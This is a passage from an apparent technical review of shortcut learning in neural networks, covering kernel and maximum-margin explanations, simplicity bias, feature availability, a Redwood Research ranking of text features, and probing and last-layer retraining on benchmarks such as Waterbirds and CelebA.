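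Bombari and Mondelli also proved that, given enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut still rises with the penalty. They further proved that very wide networks with a fixed random first layer behave like penalised linear regression even without an explicit penalty, and that the effective penalty grows with the nonlinearity of the activation function. In their simulations without an explicit penalty, a network with tanh activation relied on the shortcut, while one with a nearly linear activation hardly did.

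### Beyond linear networks

Lim and colleagues first checked their result on a two-layer ReLU network trained to separate four clusters in a plane. Increasing the share of two clusters tilted the decision boundary in their favour when the variance was large but, as the formula predicts, did not move it when the variance was very small. They also split the output of a small convolutional network into eigenfunctions and mapped the pixels each one depended on. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues depended on the background in Waterbirds, and on the edges of the face or the background rather than the hair in CelebA.

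The evidence from ResNet-18 is weaker. The researchers used a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare the true labels with what they call shortcut labels. They gave each combination of bird and background the class that the trained network predicted for most test images of that combination. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water. This label aligned better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true label did, and it matched 83% of the network's test predictions, compared with 82% for the true label.

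This label was chosen from the network's predictions, so it matches them well by construction. It differs from the true label only for waterbirds on land. The network classified 47% of those as waterbirds, so a shift of a few points would have made the two labels identical. With logistic loss, the difference in alignment on Waterbirds averaged 0.015, with a reported spread of 0.045 over five runs. On Colored-MNIST, the shortcut dominated only early in training. The two-layer network ended with a test accuracy of about 92%, compared with over 98% on ordinary digits, so colour reduced accuracy somewhat, but shape determined most of the network's answers.

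Two further experiments by the same researchers show limits of the account. In the first, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs in the training set were dark. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which contains cats and dogs, relied on the animal. The formula cannot explain this difference, because the best linear function for a dataset doesn't depend on where training starts. In the second, the researchers shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a network from scratch. The network at first classified every image as a landbird, the majority class, and later relied on the background. Yet the background label aligned less well with the top eigenfunctions than the true label did, so the eigenvalues did not indicate which feature would dominate.

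The linear argument also doesn't apply to features that a network must construct from its inputs. On the XOR data of LaBonte and Muthukumar, for example, a linear network would give both core numbers a weight of zero. Some kernel analyses of nonlinear networks avoid this problem by assumption. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) treats the score as the sum of a core part and a spurious part that share no weights, but there is no reason to expect real networks to have this structure.

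Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, but that models with one hidden layer were biased towards the shortcut. This need not contradict Lim and colleagues, because Hermann and colleagues subtract the reliance of an optimal classifier, while Lim and colleagues compare the contributions of features directly. A linear network can weight a common feature heavily and still be close to optimal, as in the example of script and wording. But the bias that appears with a hidden layer does suggest that much of the excess resistance in practical networks comes from the nonlinearity that the formulas leave out.

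The kernel can still help describe trained nonlinear networks. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, found that the kernel's top eigenfunctions align with interpretable features in several such networks, including the small language model Gemma-3-270M. This supports using eigenfunctions to identify features, but it doesn't support the formula for their weights.

### The maximum-margin explanation

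In an older account, the problem also lies in the final weights, but the loss function causes it. Logistic loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging a linear classifier's weights even after the classifier gets every training example right. The direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

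It isn't obvious why such a classifier would use a shortcut when the core feature alone separates the classes. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) begins with a case where the classifier ignores the shortcut. The core feature equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut takes the same two values and usually matches the label. With weights c on the core feature and h on the shortcut, the margin is c + h on the majority group and c − h on the minority group. Both margins must be at least 1, so any weight on the shortcut requires extra weight on the core feature, and the solution with the smallest norm has h = 0.

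Nagarajan and colleagues found that real images differ from this case in their geometry. As the number of training examples grows, separating them by core features requires a weight vector with a larger norm. Classifying the majority by the shortcut and adding a small correction for the few minority examples then requires a smaller norm than using core features for all of them. They call this a geometric skew. If r is the norm needed for the minority alone divided by the norm needed for all examples, and the shortcut takes the values ±1, the shortcut's weight is at least 1 − 2√r. With r = 0.01, this bound is 0.8, so reversing the shortcut at that weight lowers a margin of 1 to −0.6 and flips the predicted label.

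They also identified a statistical skew, which arises because training stops before it reaches the maximum-margin solution. In the four-point case with a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, the effect of reversing the shortcut settles at 2.94 nats, while the weight on the core feature grows roughly as the logarithm of training time. Halving the shortcut's relative influence therefore requires roughly squaring the training time. To isolate this effect, they built image datasets with equal majority and minority groups, then duplicated the majority tenfold. Duplication does not change the geometry, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut.

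In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed a starker failure. Each input had 300 numbers. One equalled the label, one was a shortcut with a value of ±10 whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

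Because the shortcut is large, it needs little weight. A weight of 0.1 on it gives a margin of 1, which would take a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The shortcut misclassifies the minority examples, but the model can correct those in the training set by memorising their noise. Adding up the noise of the minority examples, each multiplied by its label, gives weights that raise those examples' margins in proportion to the number of dimensions, d, while changing the other examples' margins only in proportion to √d. New minority examples have different noise, so the correction fails on them. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier behaves this way when the minority is small and the shortcut is large enough, even with fewer weights than training examples.

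Their remedy, margin control, uses losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. A classifier that relies on the shortcut has larger margins on the majority group than on the minority, so pushing the margins to be equal discourages that reliance. They proved that, in the artificial task, equal margins leave weight only on the perfect feature. One of their four losses is spectral decoupling, the penalty on large scores that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues point out that it also works in their linear task, where an assumption of the starvation theory fails.

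On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 70.8% accuracy on the worst group, and the margin-control losses reached 75.9% to 80.5%, averaged over two runs. These figures use settings chosen with group labels. The margin-control losses still improved on ordinary training when settings were chosen without group labels, reaching 74.5% to 78.7% compared with 69.1%.

### Why margins are not the only cause

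Lim and colleagues accept that maximising margins can make a classifier rely on shortcuts, but their own derivation uses squared error, which penalises margins above 1 as well as below it, and the common feature still dominates. Adding a penalty of strength κ on squared scores during training divides every weight by 1 + κ. In the office example, κ = 1 reduces the contributions from 0.64 and 0.17 to 0.32 and 0.08. Their ratio is still 3.9, and every label stays the same.

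For logistic loss, the penalty changes the balance between features, but only up to a limit. As the penalty grows, all scores approach zero and every example has nearly the same influence on the weights. Lim and colleagues proved that the ratios between the weights then approach those under squared error. On their two-dimensional data with four clusters, a ReLU network trained with a strong penalty drew almost the same boundary as one trained on squared error. Their ResNet-18 also had about the same overall accuracy on Waterbirds with squared error, logistic loss and spectral decoupling, although overall accuracy can hide the gains on the worst group that Puli and colleagues measured.

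The two theories are compatible because they assume different data. In the task of Puli and colleagues, one input equals the label exactly, so a linear network can give every example the same margin. Least squares finds that solution and ignores the shortcut. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, every useful direction contains scatter, so equal margins are impossible and the best compromise favours common features. Birds in photographs vary in pose, size and lighting, so they more closely resemble the scattered clusters. Margin control should therefore remove only part of the resistance on Waterbirds. Consistent with this, the best margin-control loss still misclassified about a fifth of the worst group.

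## Third view: the ranking of features is set before training

In the cat-and-dog experiment of Lim and colleagues, whether a network relied on colour or on the animal depended on its starting weights. On the third view, starting conditions like these usually determine which feature a network relies on. The architecture, the input format and any pretraining make some features easier to use than others, and the network learns to rely by default on the easiest feature that predicts the labels. Anyone who knew how the features ranked by ease of use could predict this default before training the classifier.

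The cleanest test uses training data in which each of two features predicts every label. If networks consistently rely on the same feature, the cause must be the network or the way the features appear in the input.

### Simplicity bias

Researchers had long suggested that networks generalise well because training favours simple rules. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) examined what happens when a simple rule competes with a complex one. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If a feature is a single number that is high for one class and low for the other, one cut separates the classes. If the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts.

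In one of their datasets, each input contained one number of the simple kind and 49 of the five-band kind, and any of the 50 was enough to classify every example. To find out which a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which removes its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple number reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 five-band numbers at once had no effect on accuracy, and neither did shuffling 249 of them in a larger version of the dataset. Networks trained without the simple number reached 100% accuracy from the same number of examples, so the five-band numbers were learnable.

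The MNIST-CIFAR test applies this design to images. Each picture joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the digits made the networks' scores unrelated to the class, while shuffling the photographs hardly changed the scores. Yet one of the four networks, GoogLeNet, classified 95.4% of the photographs correctly when it was trained on them alone.

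Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. In each input, one number separates the classes with a single threshold, a second number requires two thresholds, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the first number are larger than those on the second by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the length of the input, and the weights on the second have barely moved from their random starting values. This holds even when the first number leaves a much smaller gap between the classes than the second. A network that kept its boundary as far as possible from the examples would use both numbers, so maximizing the margin doesn't explain this preference.

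Networks can also favour a simple feature over a more predictive one. In another dataset, the simple number allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex numbers, now with seven bands, allowed 100%. Networks trained on all of them reached between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and shuffling the complex numbers changed this by only a fraction of a percentage point. All of this resistance is excess, because an optimal classifier would have followed the complex numbers. The same networks classified between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples correctly, apparently by memorising most of those that a classifier using only the simple number would get wrong, instead of using the complex numbers.

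The untrained weights on the complex number also fit the first view, in which dominant features keep a network from learning weaker ones. Shah and colleagues add a way to tell in advance which feature will dominate, since the number of straight pieces is a property of the data. The method is hard to apply to photographs, because nobody can count the pieces that a boundary between cars and trucks would need. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes the result on MNIST-CIFAR. It takes the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis of the trained networks as their most important features and reports that these generally do respond to the photograph. If this is right, simplicity determined which feature controlled the networks' answers, but not which features they learned.

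### Pixel count, noise and availability

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, looked for a ranking that could be determined from the images themselves. They drew ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colours. They divided the 45 possible pairs of features into nine datasets of five classes, so that each feature appeared exactly once in each dataset. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tested it on all 45 pairs. If one class was a plus sign with a blue circle and another was a square with a wavy texture, an image with the plus sign and the wavy texture was a conflict case. A feature's preference score was the share of test images containing it that the network assigned to that feature's class.

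The score rose almost linearly with the number of pixels a feature covered. When Wolff and Wolff made the largest features small and the smallest large, the ranking reversed. At equal pixel counts, the networks had no consistent preference for colour, shape or texture. Three kinds of noise lowered a feature's score: variation within the class (such as a blue circle whose hue changed from image to image), similarity to another class's feature, and absence from some of the class's training images. The researchers summarise their results as preference equals signal minus noise. They don't assign units or weights to the terms, so the formula predicts the direction of a change but not its size.

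Wolff and Wolff also reconsidered a finding by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who had shown ImageNet networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. On these pictures, a standard ResNet-50 chose the texture's class in 78.6% of the cases where it chose either. However, the texture covered the whole image, including the area around the object. When Wolff and Wolff masked that area, the network chose the shape's class in 66.3% of cases, and when they also halved the size of the object, the figure rose to 87.7%. They changed only the test images, so part of what looks like a network's fixed preference can be due to how much of each feature the experimenter puts into images where the features conflict.

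Varying how often a feature is present changes its predictivity, while varying its size mainly changes its availability. Hermann and colleagues separated predictivity from availability in 2023 and criticised earlier measures, including the one used in the theory of gradient starvation, for mixing the two.

Their artificial data begin with two hidden numbers for each example, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The number's sign indicates the label, so its predictivity depends only on μ. A μ of 1.28 gives 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. The researchers multiply each number by an amplification factor and by its own random direction in 100 dimensions, then add the results to form the input. Amplification makes a feature more available without making it more predictive,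 because it stretches the gap between the classes and the scatter within them by the same factor. A second control, called nesting, passes a feature through random nonlinear layers, which a network must in effect undo before it can use the feature.

The core feature's predictivity was 0.9 throughout. Networks preferred the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more amplified, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. The shortcut bias, which can be at most 1, was 0.53 in one of these cases. When the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85, the bias grew with the number of layers.

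Linear networks showed little bias. This is expected because if a feature is multiplied by 64, a linear network can divide the feature's weight by 64 and compute the same scores. The clusters of Lim and colleagues behave differently because moving a cluster's mean further out without increasing its scatter makes the marking easier to tell from noise, and therefore more predictive.

For very wide networks with one hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to derive how the two quantities trade off. They proved that a linear network has no bias at any amplification. A ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

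a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂,

where a is the amplification. With equal predictivity, the more available feature always wins. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only 1.24 times the amplification of a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 to win. The derivation assumes very little scatter and approximates the ReLU kernel with a quadratic function, so it is a rough guide at these predictivities. It also gives only the direction of the bias.

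The same preference appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew the shortcut as a circle and the core feature as a square, each coloured according to its value. When the circle was four times as available as the square, a ResNet-18 was biased towards it even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. On Waterbirds, networks classified more of the conflict cases correctly when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

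All these measures describe the input. In earlier work, Hermann and Andrew Lampinen examined the network before training. Hermann and colleagues report that when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that a linear probe could read more easily from the untrained network. This is close to a direct test of the third view, since the measurement precedes any training.

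### A shared order of learning

If the ranking is fixed in advance, networks that start from different random weights should learn in the same order, and networks with different designs might too. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, in *Let's Agree to Agree*, tested this by recording when networks first learned each training image. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, 22 of AlexNet and six of DenseNet on ImageNet. An image's accessibility score was the share of copies that classified it correctly, averaged over training, so images that networks learned early scored high.

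The scores had a correlation of 0.99 between two groups of ResNet-50 copies and 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet. The correlation between ResNet-50 and AlexNet was still 0.87, even though their final error rates were 24% and 45%. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then harder ones. Linear networks also shared an order, and nonlinear networks first learned the images that linear networks learned, then others.

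The order does not come from the images alone. AdaBoost, which combines many weak linear classifiers, learned the CIFAR-10 images in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with the networks' order. Networks do not always share an order, either. Hacohen and colleagues found that copies of one network learned examples in different orders when the data were artificial striped patches, overlapping clouds of points, or photographs with random labels.

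The order in which a network learns images doesn't directly show how it ranks features. A network may learn an image early because the background is typical of its class, or because the object is large and clearly visible. The finding does answer the objection that random starting weights could give every copy of a network a different ranking, since on natural photographs they mostly don't. On texture-driven images, though, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* finds that networks trained with different random seeds use either a few low-frequency components or many high-frequency ones, so the ranking there is not completely fixed.

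### How architecture and data change the ranking

The three designs that Hacohen and colleagues compared on ImageNet are all convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A wider comparison shows larger differences. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of fully connected layers, on features called noisy parities. Each feature is a string of bits that indicates one of two labels, depending on whether a hidden half of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Lengthening the string makes the feature less available, and reversing the label it indicates in a share of the examples makes it less predictive.

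The transformers coped better with noise but struggled to learn long strings, even when the strings were reliable and there was a large amount of data. The MLPs had more trouble with noise but kept improving on long strings as the data increased. A short, unreliable feature could therefore outrank a long, reliable one in a transformer but not in an MLP. Architecture may not explain the whole difference, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting, and Paren trained the two with different learning rates and forms of regularisation.

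The amount of training data matters in theory as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a classifier as a way of compressing labels. The total cost of a rule p, in bits, is

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length of the shortest description of the rule, N the number of training examples, and D(p) the average number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's predictions for one example. A simple shortcut has a small L and a large D, and the core feature often has the reverse. The core feature becomes the cheaper choice once

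N > (L(core) − L(shortcut)) / (D(shortcut) − D(core)).

In the mail-sorting office, whether a letter is typed or handwritten predicts the right pile for 95% of scans, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label. Suppose the wording always determines the pile, but a rule that reads it takes 10,000 more bits to describe. The wording rule then compresses the data better only above about 35,000 scans, where the 0.29 bits saved per label add up to more than the extra 10,000.

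Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits to which they had added a third feature, a watermark that a network could use only by memorising many patterns. They report that as the amount of data changed, their networks switched features in the same sequence as an ideal compressor. In this theory, each feature still has a fixed complexity, but complexity alone does not determine which feature a network uses. When two features predict every training label equally well, however, more data gives neither an advantage, so the network uses the simpler one with any amount of data. Tests such as MNIST-CIFAR use this kind of data, so their design favours the third view. They show which of two equally predictive features a network uses, but the network may still use a more predictive feature instead when data are plentiful.

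### What pretraining contributes

Text classifiers usually start from a language model pretrained on a very large body of writing. That model computes many features before it sees any labelled examples. Charles Lovering and colleagues proposed in 2021 that how easily one can extract a feature from the pretrained model, and how much evidence for or against it the fine-tuning data contain, predict its influence on the finished classifier. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tested whether the same holds when a model trains on rewards instead of labels. It found statistically significant correlations for both quantities in controlled experiments on artificial and natural text.

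The second quantity shows that pretraining sets only a starting position. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), a work on how models recall facts across languages, makes a similar distinction for one feature, the language of a text. It hypothesises that this feature takes up more of a model's internal representation when it helps to predict the answer and when it is easy to recognise. A text's language is visible in nearly every word, so on this account it should be one of the hardest features for any other to beat.

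### A ranking of 37 text features

In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to produce a general ranking of text features. Their study covered 37 features with two values each, including Spanish or English, code or prose, confident or hedged, and truthful or lying. Some were mechanical marks, such as a planted nonsense word or leetspeak, in which digits replace letters throughout. Of the 666 possible pairs of features, 663 could form a two-by-two grid.

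For each pair, the researchers trained a classifier on two opposite cells of the grid and tested it on the other two. In one case, they trained it on Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language. The researchers ran each pair a second time with the correlation reversed, which made 1,326 contests in total. One language model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, and the researchers matched the length of the test passages.

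The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. Fine-tuning updated all the weights to train the model to answer X or Y. Probing left the weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to separate the classes using the model's activations, averaged over all the tokens (words and word fragments) in the passage.

The researchers measured each contest by averaging the log-odds in favour of one feature over the other across the two conflict cells, which cancels any general leaning towards X or Y. They then gave every feature a single rating, chosen so that the difference between two features' ratings came as close as possible to the measured log-odds. Chess ratings work in much the same way. If language had a rating of 9 and code a rating of 4, the classifier should favour language by 5 nats, a probability of 0.993. The researchers call this rating strength, but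 unlike strength as defined earlier, it only compares features, so adding 10 to every rating would change no prediction.

To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, computed the ratings from the rest, and used them to predict the missing result. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. The results were also highly transitive. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes, compared with 50% for random results. Differences in length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winner barely better than chance, and the passages' vocabulary predicted it in about 67% of cases.

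Features that mark a whole passage, such as leetspeak and language, ranked near the top. Lying, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), harmful advice and references to being an AI ranked near the bottom. In a model with 27 billion weights, harmful advice became more competitive, but the other three remained weak. The ranking suggests that if a lie detector's training set happened to contain lies in one style and true statements in another, the detector would usually learn the style.

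The probe ranking was almost the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 over a sample of 100 pairs. One of the four came from a different developer and used a different tokeniser, and another was trained on different text. The fine-tuning ranking was less consistent across models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. This agreement suggests that the ranking reflects properties of the passages, or something all these models learn from text, more than the quirks of any one model.

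However, probes and fine-tuning ranked the features differently. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.63 across the 37 features, and the correlation between their measured margins was 0.52 across individual pairs. So there is no single ranking, even for one model and one set of passages.

### Why a probe follows the larger feature

For probes, the ranking follows from a short calculation. Let c be the average activation over all four cells of a grid. Let a be the change in average activation from English to Spanish, and b the change from prose to code. If the two effects simply add up, the cells have these averages:

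| Passage | Average activation | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | c + (a + b)/2 | Training, class X |
| English prose | c − (a + b)/2 | Training, class Y |
| Spanish prose | c + (a − b)/2 | Conflict case |
| English code | c − (a − b)/2 | Conflict case |

A strongly regularised linear probe points approximately from the average of one training class to the average of the other, which is the direction a + b. Its score for an activation x is (x − c) · (a + b), and a positive score means class X. For Spanish prose the score is

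½(a − b) · (a + b) = ½(|a|² − |b|²),

because the two terms that multiply a by b cancel. The score is positive if a is longer than b, and the probe then answers X, the label of the Spanish training passages. For English code the score has the same size and the opposite sign, so the probe follows the language there too.

Each feature's rating is therefore half the squared length of its activation difference. If three features have lengths of 3, 2 and 1, the first beats the second by 2.5, the second beats the third by 1.5, and the first beats the third by 4, the sum of those margins. This explains why one number per feature is enough, why the results are so transitive, and why reversing the correlation seldom changes a probe's results. Training on Spanish prose and English code gives the direction a − b, and the score for Spanish code is again ½(|a|² − |b|²).

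The measured activation differences predicted the probe ratings well, even for odd features such as text in capitals. The fit isn't perfect, since real features don't add up exactly and the noise in the activations varies with direction. Averaging over a passage also favours a feature that changes every token over one that changes only a few, much as pixel count favoured large shapes in Wolff and Wolff's experiments.

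The probe result supports the third view most fully, because one can compute the ranking from the pretrained model without training a classifier. It is also the easiest case, since a probe, unlike fine-tuning, cannot change the activations it reads. Features such as planted strings did much better in fine-tuning than their average activation differences would suggest, possibly because the model learned to attend to them. A measurement at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, predicted the fine-tuning ratings better than one averaged over the passage (rank correlation 0.85 versus 0.63). Pretraining therefore fixes much, but not all, of the fine-tuning ranking.

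### Limits of the Redwood study

Humans came up with the study's experiments and wrote the report, while AI systems mostly carried the experiments out. The researchers spot-checked the passages and the main numbers but did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, and give about an 80% chance that the overall story is right. They are most concerned about how the passages were generated. If the model that wrote them made some features more conspicuous than others, part of the ranking would reflect how that model writes.

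Some results contradict the idea that each feature has one fixed rating. When the model was fine-tuned on passages that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad, it learned mood. When the passages were either confident and sad or hedged and happy, it learned confidence. Only the pairing changed, so both results can't come from fixed ratings. The same kind of reversal occurred when sycophancy competed with hedging or with remarks in parentheses. Reversals were more common when the two features had similar effects on the activations, but the researchers couldn't find a rule that predicted them.

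Results were also unstable when the two features were similar in strength. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage, and repeating a run on the same data sometimes changed which feature won. The high share of correctly predicted winners is therefore due in large part to pairs that differed widely in strength. The researchers also tried to change the winner with instructions, exaggerated features and counterexamples, and had more success with fine-tuned models than with probes.

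The scale worked less well for six competing features than for two. When six features varied together, probes and fine-tuning only partly agreed, and their agreement depended on which layer of the model the probe read. Real training sets contain far more than two correlated features, and any two of them are seldom equally predictive. The ratings predict well which of two equally predictive features a model will use, but they don't show how much more predictive the lower-ranked feature would have to be for the model to use it instead.

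## Is the weaker feature missing or only outweighed?

Two closely related tests, training a probe and retraining the last layer, distinguish the first two views. Both should recover the weaker feature if the network learned it but gave it too little weight, and neither should if the network never learned it.

### Probing and retraining

A probe for the weaker feature usually takes its input from the layer just before the output, and its training data must not correlate that feature with the dominant one. For example, suppose a classifier sorts invoices from letters, and the invoices are usually typed and the letters handwritten. A probe for the wording also needs handwritten invoices and typed letters in its training data, or it could score well by detecting handwriting instead.

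To retrain the last layer, researchers discard its weights and fit new ones on balanced data, in which conflict cases are as common as the rest. They leave the earlier layers unchanged. Because the last layer is a linear classifier, this amounts to training a probe for the core feature.

Retraining also lets us roughly divide the original network's errors by cause. Suppose the office network classifies 60% of typed letters correctly, and 85% after retraining, while a network trained on mail in which script and label are unrelated reaches 90%. Weighting then accounts for 25 points of the 30-point gap, and the other 5 come from wording that the earlier layers never learned to extract properly.

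A network may not use every feature that a probe can decode from it. Random weights preserve much of the input, and pretraining adds features that the new task may not need, so a probe's score means little without the score from the same network before it was trained on the task. If a linear probe fails to find a feature, the network may still encode it nonlinearly. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard, under which a pattern of activity represents a feature if a decoder can reliably read the feature from it and if changing the pattern changes the network's behaviour as expected.

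### Early evidence for missing features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed networks before and after training on images of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. Before training, a probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network, and could decode shape and texture well above chance.

They then trained the network on images in which colour and shape each predicted every label. Afterwards colour was almost perfectly decodable, but shape was harder to decode from two of the upper layers than it had been in the untrained network. Training had removed information about shape, whereas gradient starvation predicts only that the feature would fail to develop.

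A second experiment tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more predictive hard one. Each input had 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16, while the hard feature required an XOR computation on the rest. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied the easy feature's match rate from 50% to 100%. At a match rate of 80%, the network already relied more on the easy feature than on the hard one.

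The probe could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still decode individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept the information needed for the hard feature without combining it. This is good evidence that the feature was missing, although the networks had only 256 training examples, which is few for learning a hard rule.

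### Retraining on the standard benchmarks

Two years later, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the opposite on the standard benchmarks. They trained networks in the ordinary way, then fitted a new last layer on a part of the validation data in which every group was equally large. They compared the results with group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst group changed as follows:

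| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is words such as "never". The CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell by one to five points, as expected when a model relies less on a feature that usually helps.

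Kirichenko and colleagues also removed the dominant feature instead of reweighting it. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds without any conflict cases, and it classified only 38.4% of the worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The network's score for an image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird therefore contributed to the score even when the background outweighed it.

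In the same experiment, the network trained only on grey backgrounds had never seen a link between bird and background, but it classified only 75.2% of the worst group correctly on the original images. The network trained on the usual correlation did about as poorly, at 73.8%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently lower worst-group accuracy as much as a learned shortcut does, which complicates the usual reading of Waterbirds.

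Waterbirds is also a weak test of whether training on a shortcut prevents a network from learning the core feature. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a new last layer, leaving the rest of the network untrained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the whole network first. Most of what the last layer needed to recognise birds was therefore present before fine-tuning, and the benchmark shows that fine-tuning did not erase it.

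Their comparison with group DRO is more informative. In their runs on Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% on the worst group and group DRO scored 90.6%. After the last layer of both networks was retrained, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. On five other datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, special training methods also improved on ordinary training by no more than one or two points once the last layer had been retrained. This suggests that those methods had mostly been changing the weights on features that ordinary training had already learned.

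The last layer accounts for less of a network's preference for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a standard ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. When shape and texture indicated different classes, the network then chose the shape's class in 34.0% of cases, up from 21.4%. A network trained entirely on those images did so in 81.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer therefore produced about a fifth of the increase that full training did.

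Recent work has kept last-layer retraining but revised the explanation of why it works. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) still describes it as the state of the art for accuracy on minority groups. Retraining sometimes helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training data, which was puzzling because the refitted layer should have learned the same weights again. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, in which the activations for all training examples of a class converge on one point, but their measurements did not support this.

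They found instead that retraining gave no improvement when the groups had the same proportions as in the original training. The methods that seemed to work without balanced groups were balancing them indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to examples that the original network classified badly, many of which are conflict cases. So the last layer's weights largely depend on the mix of examples used to fit it, and the weight on the weaker feature is about right for the training mix but too low for the balanced test.

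### Equal roles, unequal shares

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether a feature's importance can be judged by how much of the network's activity it accounts for. They trained a small network to compute two features with equal roles in the task, each through its own output. One feature was the value of a single input bit, and the other was whether the sum of four other bits was odd or even. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs.

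They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations each feature could predict. In the example that Lampinen and colleagues give in their later paper, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Three influences stood out:

- **Complexity.** There are several ways to build a nonlinear feature from its inputs, and these spread its variance over more directions.
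- **Learning order.** Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had the larger share.
- **Prevalence.** A feature present in 10% of the inputs had a smaller share than an equally difficult one present in half of them, even though the network reported both correctly. Prevalence here means only how often the feature is present, since each feature had its own output.

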